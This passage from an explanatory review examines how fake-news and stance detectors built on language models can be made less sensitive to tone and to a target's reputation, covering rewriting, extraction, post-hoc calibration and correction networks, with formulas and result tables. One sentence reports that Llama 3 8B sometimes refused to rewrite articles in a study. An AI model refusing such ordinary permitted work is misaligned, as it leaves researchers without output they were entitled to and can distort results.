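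They did not test SMF on zero-shot language models because they considered these models already robust. But many of Llama's verdicts changed in the experiments on tone, which is a good reason to run that test.

### Adding an extracted event to the article

A detector could read both the original article and a version with less style, in case rewriting removes useful details. In *FACTGUARD*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract each article's topic and main content. They separately had GPT-3.5 check for anything that contradicted common sense. A smaller model (BERT for Chinese, RoBERTa for English) then combined the article, the extraction and GPT-3.5's comments, and learned how much weight to give the comments.

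He and colleagues tested the FactGuard detector on Weibo21, a set of Chinese social media posts, and on a version of GossipCop with many more real articles than fake ones. The scores are macro-F1 out of 100.

| Material the detector reads | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Article only | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| Extraction only | 69.0 | 76.9 |
| Extraction and comments | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| Article and comments | 77.2 | 77.9 |
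| All three | 80.1 | 80.5 |

Adding the extraction to the article and comments raised the score by about 3 points on both datasets. Replacing the article with the extraction lowered it by almost 8 points on Weibo21 and made no real difference on GossipCop. The extraction may have removed important facts from the Weibo21 posts, or it may have removed useful clues in their style. An ordinary test set can't show which, because style still helps when the test articles resemble the training articles.

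FactGuard's results provide little evidence about its robustness to tone. He and colleagues describe the extraction as a way to reduce the influence of style, but the main tests did not change any article's style. The full detector also still takes the original text as input, so tone can influence it directly.

In any case, the extraction may not remove tone. For a false post about the Chinese doctor Zhong Nanshan travelling to Beijing during a COVID-19 outbreak, the extracted content still called him "the brightest star" and saluted him. FactGuard gave the post a 0.46 probability of being fake without the extraction and 0.81 with it, but the increase can't have come from removing the praise.

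### Background text with a gate

Guo and colleagues extended SheepDog with background information. They asked GPT-4o for "extra information" about each article and trained a detector to combine the answer with the article. Their method, gated cross attention, first finds the parts of the background text that relate to each word of the article. A gate then decides how much of this information to use:

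$$R = g \odot B + (1-g) \odot Z$$

Here $Z$ represents the article, $B$ the related background and $R$ the combination that the detector judges. The symbol $\odot$ means that the calculation happens separately for each number in the representation. The detector relies on the article where $g$ is close to 0 and on the background where $g$ is close to 1.

Averaged over joyful, happy, sad and angry rewrites, the new detector's accuracy was 1.4 points higher than SheepDog's on PolitiFact and LUN and about half a point higher on GossipCop. The gains on unaltered articles were similar or slightly larger, at 1.8 points on PolitiFact, 1.4 on LUN and 0.8 on GossipCop. The background text thus seems to have made the detector a little more accurate in general, but no less sensitive to emotion.

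The gate was necessary for even this small gain. On LUN's emotional articles, SheepDog had an average accuracy of 87.1% without any background text. Adding the background without a gate lowered it to 84.7%, and adding it with the gate raised it to 88.5%. (The version without a gate also lacked a training objective that matched each article to its own background text, so the gate may not deserve all the credit.)

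The detector also had help in the test that it would not have in practice. GPT-4o wrote the background text from the *original* article, and the experimenters reused it for every emotional version, but someone checking an emotional rewrite usually has only the rewrite. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to keep the background constant while the emotion changed. However, the background may have carried over the original's calmer wording, and GPT-4o may have memorized fact-checks that debunked some of these old stories. Writing the background from the emotional version would give a more realistic estimate of the gain.

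### What neutral rewriting discards and costs

Tahmasebi and colleagues reproduce a fake story about a White House chef who resigned because President Trump ate only fast food. In the original, an aide complains that she only fetched orders from drive-through windows and scooped the president's ice cream from its carton. The neutral version drops the aide's quotations and replaces the ice cream with "ready meals", which the original never mentions. It also says the president's eating habits were "reportedly" the reason for the resignation.

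The rewriting changed more than tone. It removed the ice cream, an absurd detail that might have made a careful reader suspicious. It also added "reportedly", which weakens the claim, because it can be true that someone reported a reason even if the reason is false. SheepDog classified the original as fake and the neutral version as real, while AdSent classified both as fake. AdSent may have learned to judge this kind of text from other clues, but no training can restore the missing detail.

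Rewriting also takes a lot of computation. A language model can score the words "fake" and "real" with one calculation over an article, but it needs another calculation for every word or part of a word that it writes. Rewriting a 600-word article can therefore take hundreds of calculations before the verdict. Tahmasebi and colleagues found rewriting so slow that they ran their experiments on altered articles only once, instead of the usual ten times. The methods differ in how much rewriting they still require after training.

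| Method | Extra text a language model writes for each new article | Detector reads the original wording |
|---|---|---|
| SheepDog | none | yes |
| AdSent | neutral version | no |
| SMF | paraphrase, summary or neutral version | no |
| FactGuard | extraction and comments | yes |
| FactGuard-D | none | yes |
| Gated cross attention | background text | yes |

FactGuard-D is a copy of FactGuard that needs less computation and reads only the article. It is trained by distillation, learning to reproduce the full detector's internal representation. In tests by He and colleagues, it scored 78.8 on Weibo21 and 79.0 on GossipCop, less than 2 points below the full version. A similar copy of AdSent would save the computation spent on rewriting, but it would read the original tone again and might learn to use it.

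Conversion also fails when the language model refuses to rewrite an article, as Llama 3 8B sometimes did for Wan and colleagues. If a model refused to neutralise fake articles more often than real ones, the refusals could become a shortcut.

None of these methods removes the target-prior shortcut. A neutral version of the flood fund story still names Mayor Lang, and extraction may make a target more prominent, as when the extracted topic opens with Zhong Nanshan's name. Variants with other targets might need new labels, so training on variants with other speakers would be easier. For stance detection, Li and colleagues instead used altered texts to train a separate network that corrects a language model's answers.

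## Trials of correcting the verdict afterwards

A developer can also adjust the model's answer without changing the article, the prompt or the model. Researchers call this post-hoc calibration. The hard part is estimating how far tone or reputation moved the answer, because the answer does not show this.

### Two meanings of calibration

In statistics, a detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the articles to which it gives a 0.8 probability of being fake should be fake. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) use "calibration" to mean removing a model's tendency to favour one answer whatever the input. They note that this is a separate goal from matching confidence to accuracy.

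A detector's confidence can be accurate even when its verdicts lean one way, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose 60% of articles are fake and a detector gives every article a 0.6 probability of being fake. Its confidence is exactly right, but it labels every article fake, so its recall is 100% for fake articles and 0% for real ones. Another detector might correctly identify 80% of the fake articles and 80% of the real ones, with a stated confidence of 99% each time. It doesn't lean either way, but its confidence is far too high because it is right only 80% of the time. The methods in this section aim to remove a lean towards one verdict.

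### Dividing out a lean

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, was biased towards answers that were frequent in the prompt's worked examples, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common in its training text. In one case, reordering the four film reviews in the prompt raised the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54% to 93%.

To measure the lean, they replaced the item to be judged with text that has no content, such as "N/A". After two worked examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being a positive review. The correction divides the probability of each answer by its probability for the content-free text. For a detector of fake news, with $p$ the probability for an article and $p_0$ the probability for the content-free text, it gives

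$$q(\text{fake}) = \frac{p(\text{fake})/p_0(\text{fake})}{p(\text{fake})/p_0(\text{fake}) + p(\text{real})/p_0(\text{real})}$$

When the prompt contained no worked examples, this correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on sorting news by topic and from 71.6% to 75.8% on film reviews. Two of the datasets asked whether one sentence follows from another, which resembles checking a claim against evidence. Accuracy rose from 30.4% to 48.2% on one and stayed at 57.8% on the other.

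In terms of log-odds, the division is a subtraction:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

With "N/A" as the content-free text, the correction subtracts the same amount for every article. If anger raises the log-odds of "fake" by 1, the log-odds for the angry and neutral versions of a story still differ by 1 after the correction. The original method can therefore remove a general preference for the word "fake", but it can't remove either shortcut.

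A correction for the target-prior shortcut would need a content-free text that names the target. Suppose a model gives the flood fund story a 0.70 probability of being fake, and gives 0.60 when the prompt contains only the words "Mayor Peter Lang". Dividing the first probability by the second gives 0.70/0.60 = 1.17 for "fake", and the same step gives 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 for "real", so the corrected probability of "fake" is 1.17/(1.17 + 0.75) = 0.61. The verdict is still fake, but a story that started at 0.55 would drop to 0.45 and be judged real.

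Zhao and colleagues did not try this. In their tests of factual knowledge, they adapted the content-free text to the task, but they removed the subject ("N/A was born in") rather than keeping it.

The result also depends on the dummy text. For news topics, accuracy was 57.3% with "abc" and 65.5% with a string of random letters, compared with 48.5% without correction. *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that a dummy text can introduce a bias. In a task about whether a sentence answers a question, using "N/A" for both the sentence and the question made the model lean towards yes, apparently because the two texts matched. A fact-checking prompt with "N/A" as both the claim and the evidence might make the model lean towards "supported" for the same reason.

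### When the correction removes too much

Dividing by the answer to a bare mention of Lang assumes that this answer should have been 50%. That is right only if fake and real stories about him are equally common. If the true share of fake stories is $\pi$, the correction should put the justified part of the prior back:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

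| True share of fake stories about Lang | What 0.70 should become |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.61 |
| 60% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.86 |

If 60% of the stories about Lang are fake, the model's prior was accurate and 0.70 needed no correction. The story at 0.55 is then still more likely fake than real, so changing its verdict makes an error more likely.

Estimating $\pi$ requires a recent sample of fact-checked stories about the same person, and Zhu and colleagues' Weibo data showed that such shares can change quickly. A developer might still choose 50% for everyone on grounds of fairness, but would lose some accuracy.

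The correction also assumes that reputation shifts the verdict on every article by the same amount. If the prompt includes the city's accounts, Lang's reputation may not affect the model's verdict, and subtracting its usual effect would then bias the verdict in his favour.

Finally, subtracting a constant moves the threshold between "fake" and "real" but doesn't change how the articles are ranked. Zhao and colleagues describe a film review prompt with which GPT-3 ranked reviews well but called too many positive. Requiring a probability of 0.68 for "positive" instead of 0.50 gave an accuracy of 94%. In the experiment on tone, by contrast, Llama 3.1 8B had an average recall of only 57% on the original GossipCop articles, so moving the threshold would probably balance its errors without preventing many of them.

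### Subtracting a shortcut learned in training

Instead of using a dummy prompt, a researcher can train part of a detector to represent the shortcut and then discard that part. Zhu and colleagues did this for names in ENDEF. One branch of the detector reads only the names in a post and gives log-odds $r_E$. The other reads the whole post and gives $r_P$. During training, ENDEF combines them as

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(0.8\,r_P + 0.2\,r_E)$$

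where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{combined}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{names}}$$

so the names branch must also predict the label on its own. When a new post arrives, ENDEF drops the names branch and uses $\sigma(r_P)$.

Suppose hoaxers often write about Mayor Lang. For a fake post about him, the names branch might give 2.0 and the content branch 0.5. The combined log-odds are 0.8, a probability of 0.69, but in use the detector gives a probability of 0.62. Because the names branch already accounts for Lang's reputation in training, learning it helps the content branch less. The content branch could still learn it, since it also reads the names.

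Zhu and colleagues added ENDEF to five small detectors, trained them on items from 2017 or earlier and tested them on items from 2018. Macro-F1 rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points on Weibo and by 0.1 to 1.1 points on GossipCop. They attribute the difference to Weibo's much shorter posts, which contain fewer other clues. They also hid a few random words or names during training, and the published results do not separate the effect of doing so from the effect of the extra branch.

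They then ran the detectors on ten months of posts from their own detection system in 2021, of which 30,977 were real and 774 fake. Adding ENDEF raised the detectors' macro-F1 by 0.6% to 2.6%. Company rules prevented them from publishing the actual scores.

These gains are small given how much the link between names and labels on Weibo had shifted by 2018. The study does not break down errors by name or swap any names, so it is unclear how much less the detectors relied on names.

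ENDEF may also encourage the sentiment shortcut. Zhu and colleagues regard writing style and emotion as signals that generalise better than names, and the version they deployed, BERT-Emo with ENDEF, takes emotional features as input. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ENDEF's verdicts changed considerably with an article's emotion.

For fact-checking with evidence, a detector can estimate what it would have answered without the evidence and subtract that:

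$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r(\text{claim, evidence}) - \lambda\, r(\text{claim alone})$$

If the log-odds of "fake" are 1.2 with the evidence and 0.9 from the claim alone, then $\lambda = 1$ leaves 0.3, and the probability falls from 0.77 to 0.57. This is the content-free correction with the claim in place of "N/A", and it can also remove too much. The claim that 5G causes COVID-19 is implausible whatever evidence comes with it, and the subtraction would discard that knowledge. *Causal-GATNet* uses a variant that blocks only the evidence likely to introduce bias and takes the difference between the predictions with and without that evidence.

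*Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing* (2023) objects that such corrections happen only at the testing stage and are hard to adapt. A fixed $\lambda$, for example, can remove too much from one claim and too little from another. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Debias*, address this with a two-branch fact-checker that adapts the strength of the correction. Its constraint uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ that SheepDog uses:

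$$JS(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

Dual-Debias did better than earlier methods on two fact-checking datasets, PolitiHop in English and CHEF in Chinese, and on a "symmetric" version of each. *Causal Walk* (2024) explains how to build a symmetric version of PolitiHop. GPT-4 wrote a parallel claim for each original one, with evidence that gave the new claim the opposite label. If both claims are about Mayor Lang, his name therefore no longer predicts the label.

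This tests veracity directly, and a good score on symmetric data shows that a detector does not depend entirely on topics and keywords. But the score does not show how much any one cue matters, and neither dataset varies tone while keeping the facts the same.

### A network that corrects the model's answers

Li and colleagues developed the most elaborate correction for the two shortcuts, though for stance detection rather than veracity. They call it FACTUAL, short for Counterfactual Augmented Calibration Network. It starts from the assumption that a model's observed answer is the product of an unbiased judgement and a bias:

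$$P_{\text{obs}} = P_{\text{unbiased}}(y \mid x, t)\; P_{\text{bias}}(y \mid C)$$

Here $x$ is the text, $t$ the target, $y$ the stance and $C$ whatever causes the bias, such as tone or an attitude to the target. Dividing by $P_{\text{bias}}$ would recover the unbiased judgement, as in the content-free correction. Li and colleagues argue that the bias varies with tone and target, so one estimate of it can't serve for all texts. They therefore train a network, $f_{\text{Cal}}$, to correct the judgement of each text separately.

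The large model receives a prompt with four worked examples and writes a verdict with reasons. RoBERTa, trained for this on texts with known stances, then predicts the stance from the text, the verdict and the reasons, and its prediction is the final answer.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write two kinds of counterfactual variant for the training data. The first rewords the text and the target and changes the text's emotion, but keeps the stance. The second makes the smallest change that reverses the stance.

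| Version | Text | Stance towards Lang |
|---|---|---|
| Original | What a wonderful day, Mayor Lang has finally resigned. | against |
| Restyled | Mayor Lang should have gone years ago. It's a disgrace that it took this long. | against |
| Reversed | What a sad day, Mayor Lang has resigned. | favour |

Training on the restyled texts teaches the network that tone can change without the stance changing. It does less to counter attitudes to the target, because the variants reword the target but never replace it with another, such as Moss in place of Lang. The rewording may still help a little, since "the city's mayor" may call up Lang's reputation less strongly than his name does.

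Three researchers who had not worked on the project checked 500 variants. On average, they judged that 91% of the restyled texts and 89% of the reversed ones matched the instructions.

The network trains on all three kinds of text together:

$$L = L_{\text{original}} + L_{\text{restyled}} + L_{\text{reversed}}$$

The first two terms are ordinary cross-entropy losses. The preprint prints the third, with $\tilde{x}_i$ for the reversed text, in an unusual form:

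$$L_{\text{reversed}} = \sum_i y_i \log f_{\text{Cal}}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

It has no minus sign, and $y_i$ is the *original* label. Minimising it makes the original stance less probable for the reversed text, as intended. But the logarithm has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing this term indefinitely while the other two get worse. With three labels, the term also doesn't specify which of the remaining two is correct. The usual form would be $-\sum_i \tilde{y}_i \log f_{\text{Cal}}(\tilde{x}_i)$, with $\tilde{y}_i$ the reversed label. The printed version may be a misprint, and the released code should show which form was used. A neutral text also has no opposite stance, so it isn't obvious what label its reversed version should have.

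### Results in stance detection

The first tests used targets that also appeared in the network's training data. The table shows results for Sem16, the collection of tweets. In it, "tone bias" is Bias-SSC, the average lean across tones, and "target bias" is Bias-TPB, the average lean across targets. F1 is the average for "favour" and "against".

| Version | GPT-3.5: F1 | Tone bias | Target bias | LLaMA-2-70b: F1 | Tone bias | Target bias |
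|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 73.3 | 18.1 | 13.5 | 68.0 | 27.5 | 27.6 |
| Corrected, no variants in training | 70.4 | 12.9 | 11.8 | 71.6 | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| Corrected, reversed texts only | 74.1 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 71.3 | 13.1 | 13.3 |
| Corrected, restyled texts only | 71.7 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 69.4 | 10.7 | 14.8 |
| Corrected, both kinds | 76.2 | 11.3 | 7.7 | 73.8 | 9.6 | 5.5 |

The full method reduced both kinds of bias and raised F1 for both models. It reduced bias much more than the warnings in the prompt did.

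Li and colleagues also report reductions on P-Stance and VAST, but some of those figures need checking. For both models on P-Stance and for LLaMA-2 on VAST, each bias score without the variants exceeds the score with them by an exact whole number, as with 19.15 and 17.15. Six such differences are very unlikely to occur by chance. For GPT-3.5 on VAST, the uncorrected target bias is 18.4 in one table and 8.4 in another. If the lower figure is right, the correction reduces the bias by only 1.4 points, to 7.0.

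Lower bias often did not come with higher accuracy. Without any variants, correction reduced both of GPT-3.5's bias scores but also lowered its F1 by 3 points. With restyled texts only, its tone bias was the lowest of all, but its F1 was still below what it scored without correction. LLaMA-2-7b, which Li and colleagues fine-tuned on Sem16, had an F1 of 72.7, close to the corrected LLaMA-2-70b's 73.8, but its target bias was 25.1, compared with 5.5 for the corrected model.

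The harder test used targets that were absent from the network's training data. Li and colleagues call this "zero-shot", although the network was trained on the task itself. The table gives F1 for GPT-3.5 on Sem16.

| New target | GPT-3.5 alone | Corrected, no variants | Corrected, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 64.2 | 63.3 | 72.8 |
| Hillary Clinton | 78.7 | 72.7 | 80.3 |
| Feminist movement | 73.2 | 60.9 | 75.8 |
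| Legalisation of abortion | 72.8 | 62.1 | 68.8 |
| Atheism | 65.2 | 41.7 | 66.5 |
| Climate change | 75.2 | 67.8 | 71.0 |
| Average | 71.5 | 61.4 | 72.5 |

Without the variants, correction made every result worse and lowered the average by 10 points. With them, it raised the average only 1 point above that of GPT-3.5 alone. This gain came entirely from the tweets about Trump. On the other five targets, the corrected answers scored 0.6 points lower on average than GPT-3.5 alone. LLaMA-2 gained more, from 65.1 to 69.6. There are no bias scores for new targets on Sem16, so the large reductions in bias have been shown only for targets the network was trained on.

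### Correcting a bias or giving a second opinion

Li and colleagues describe the network as an approximate inverse of the model's bias. The arithmetic doesn't support this, because the large model gives only a verdict, without probabilities. A verdict of "against" amounts to a probability of 1 for "against" and 0 for the other labels. Dividing these by any bias and rescaling gives 1 and 0 again. To change a verdict, RoBERTa must therefore rely on the text and the model's reasons.

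RoBERTa seems to work more like a second classifier that uses the first one's answer as an input than like a corrector. On VAST, GPT-3.5 alone scored 70.1 and LLaMA-2 scored 67.3, but their corrected scores were almost the same, at 80.0 and 79.6. RoBERTa trained on VAST by itself scored 73.2, better than either large model alone. The wording of the prompt also mattered less after correction. Across three prompts on Sem16, GPT-3.5's F1 ranged from 65.4 to 73.3 before correction and from 73.6 to 76.2 after it. Li and colleagues credit the model's written reasons for this stability, but the scores would also be stable if RoBERTa's classifications were largely independent of the large model's output.

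RoBERTa still relies heavily on GPT-3.5's verdict and reasons. On new Sem16 targets, it scored 33.4 without them and 61.4 with them. But GPT-3.5 alone scored 10 points higher than that, so RoBERTa must have changed many correct verdicts to wrong ones.

Training RoBERTa on the same texts and variants, but without the large model's output, could separate the two explanations. If it did as well on familiar targets as the version that sees the output, there would be little reason to say that version was correcting the large model's bias. The published comparison includes RoBERTa only without the variants and gives no bias scores for it.

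A more basic difficulty is that an observed probability doesn't show how much of an answer is judgement and how much is bias. A probability of 0.70 could also be an unbiased 0.70, an unbiased 0.61 combined with a lean of 0.60, or pure bias with no judgement. Labelled examples don't fully resolve this, because training on them favours any change that reduces errors. The network will therefore also learn to fix misread sarcasm or a misunderstood definition of "neutral", neither of which has to involve tone or the target.

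### Calibrating a panel of judges

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that a similar problem affects panels of models. Developers often ask several models to score the same item and trust the answer on which they agree, but the models may agree because they share a bias. In the simplest case, the scores $x$ of the panel are

$$x = uq + vc$$

where $q$ is the quality to be judged, $c$ is an irrelevant feature, and $u$ and $v$ describe how strongly each model responds to them. If $q$ and $c$ are independent and follow the same normal distribution, rotating $u$ and $v$ together gives a different account of which direction is quality but exactly the same pattern of scores. No number of additional scores can show which account is right.

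Counterfactual variants can. If a rewrite changes $c$ and leaves $q$ alone, the change in the scores depends only on $v$ and on noise. VoirDire collects these changes, $\Delta$, over many pairs of original and rewritten items and averages their products in a matrix:

$$G = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \Delta_i \Delta_i^{\top}$$

It then shrinks the part of each set of scores that lies in the sensitive directions,

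$$\tilde{x} = x - \alpha\,\frac{Gx}{\lambda_{\max}(G)}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(G)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $G$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength between 0 and 1. Finally, it gives less weight to models that react strongly to the rewrites.

Suppose a rewrite raises model A's score by 2 and leaves model B's unchanged. With $\alpha = 0.5$, VoirDire halves A's scores and keeps B's. If the rewrite instead raises both scores by 1, the sensitive direction is the average of the two models. With $\alpha = 1$, VoirDire removes that average completely, along with any accurate information that both models' scores captured. The method works best when the models differ in how they respond to the irrelevant feature and to quality.

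Shin and Sala include a direct test on veracity. Twenty small open models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) scored statements from LIAR2 for accuracy, and the experimenters converted the scores to true or false. VoirDire was right 68.6% of the time and a simple majority vote 67.8%, a difference of about 15 correct verdicts on roughly 1,950 test statements. Unlike a majority vote, VoirDire also used labelled statements to choose its settings. The $\alpha$ chosen for LIAR2 was only 0.1, so VoirDire barely adjusted the scores.

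The test has no bearing on tone or targets, because the rewrites changed features such as formatting and length, and Shin and Sala instructed the rewriting model to preserve sentiment.

A separate test is more encouraging for the general approach. Ten models rated answers to questions from 1 to 10, before and after a rewrite added invented references. The panel's average score moved by 0.33 points, the best earlier method's by 0.29 and VoirDire's by 0.23. For rewrites with elaborate formatting, the scores moved by 0.51, 0.42 and 0.30 points, respectively. Unlike Bias-SSC and Bias-TPB, this test measures a cue's influence directly.

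Calibration also carried over to related cues. When VoirDire trained on a line crediting the answer to an expert or a reference handbook, it kept about 99% or more of its advantage on answers with invented references. Training on one emotion might similarly reduce the effect of others, but Shin and Sala did not test this.

### What a corrector for news would need

Li and colleagues tested FACTUAL only on stance detection, and similar systems have been applied only to that task. *Debiasing Large Language Models in Thai Political Stance Detection via Counterfactual Calibration* (Sermsri and Panboonyuen, 2025) adapts the idea to Thai politics. Its system, *ThaiFACTUAL*, reached a macro-F1 of 73.5 and cut bias by 55%, but with only 270 labelled samples about three politicians. *Logical Data Augmentation for Debiased Zero-Shot Stance Detection* also combines a calibration network with counterfactual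 methods.

Adapting such a network to judge veracity would take more than changing the labels. The text usually shows an author's stance, so a small model like RoBERTa can reasonably correct a large one. But the text doesn't show whether Mayor Lang spent the money, and the small model has less knowledge to draw on than the model it is correcting. If it were trained on GossipCop, it might learn to recognise the house style of E! Online and overrule the larger model on that basis, which would add a shortcut.

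Restyled variants would transfer fairly easily if someone checked their facts. Reversed variants would be harder to transfer, because changing "two million dollars" to "three million" makes a true story false, but changing the amount in a false story usually leaves it false. The experimenters would have to change the evidence along with the claim, as in the symmetric datasets, and let the corrector read both.

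A much simpler corrector might avoid some of these problems by seeing only the model's log-odds $r$ and the article's tone $z$. Using neutral and emotional versions of the same articles, an experimenter could measure the average effect of each tone and subtract it:

$$r' = r - b(z), \qquad b(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[r(X_i(z)) - r(X_i(\text{neutral}))\big]$$

If anger raised the log-odds of "fake" by 0.8 on average, the corrector would lower an angry article's probability of being fake from 0.70 to 0.51. It couldn't learn an outlet's style or a politician's name, because the article's text isn't one of its inputs. But it would remove only the average effect, so it would overcorrect some articles and undercorrect others. It would also need the model's probabilities and a reliable way to classify tone.

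Paired articles show how far tone moves a verdict, but not what the verdict should be. Subtracting the effect of anger makes the model treat angry articles as it treats neutral ones, but Llama 3.1 8B identified only a quarter of the fake GossipCop articles in their neutral versions. The experimenter would therefore still need labelled articles to decide how readily the model should call articles fake overall.

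As with name masking, the effect of a target's name on the verdict may come from prejudice or from relevant knowledge. Even if the effect is measured perfectly, a correction based only on its size will remove both.
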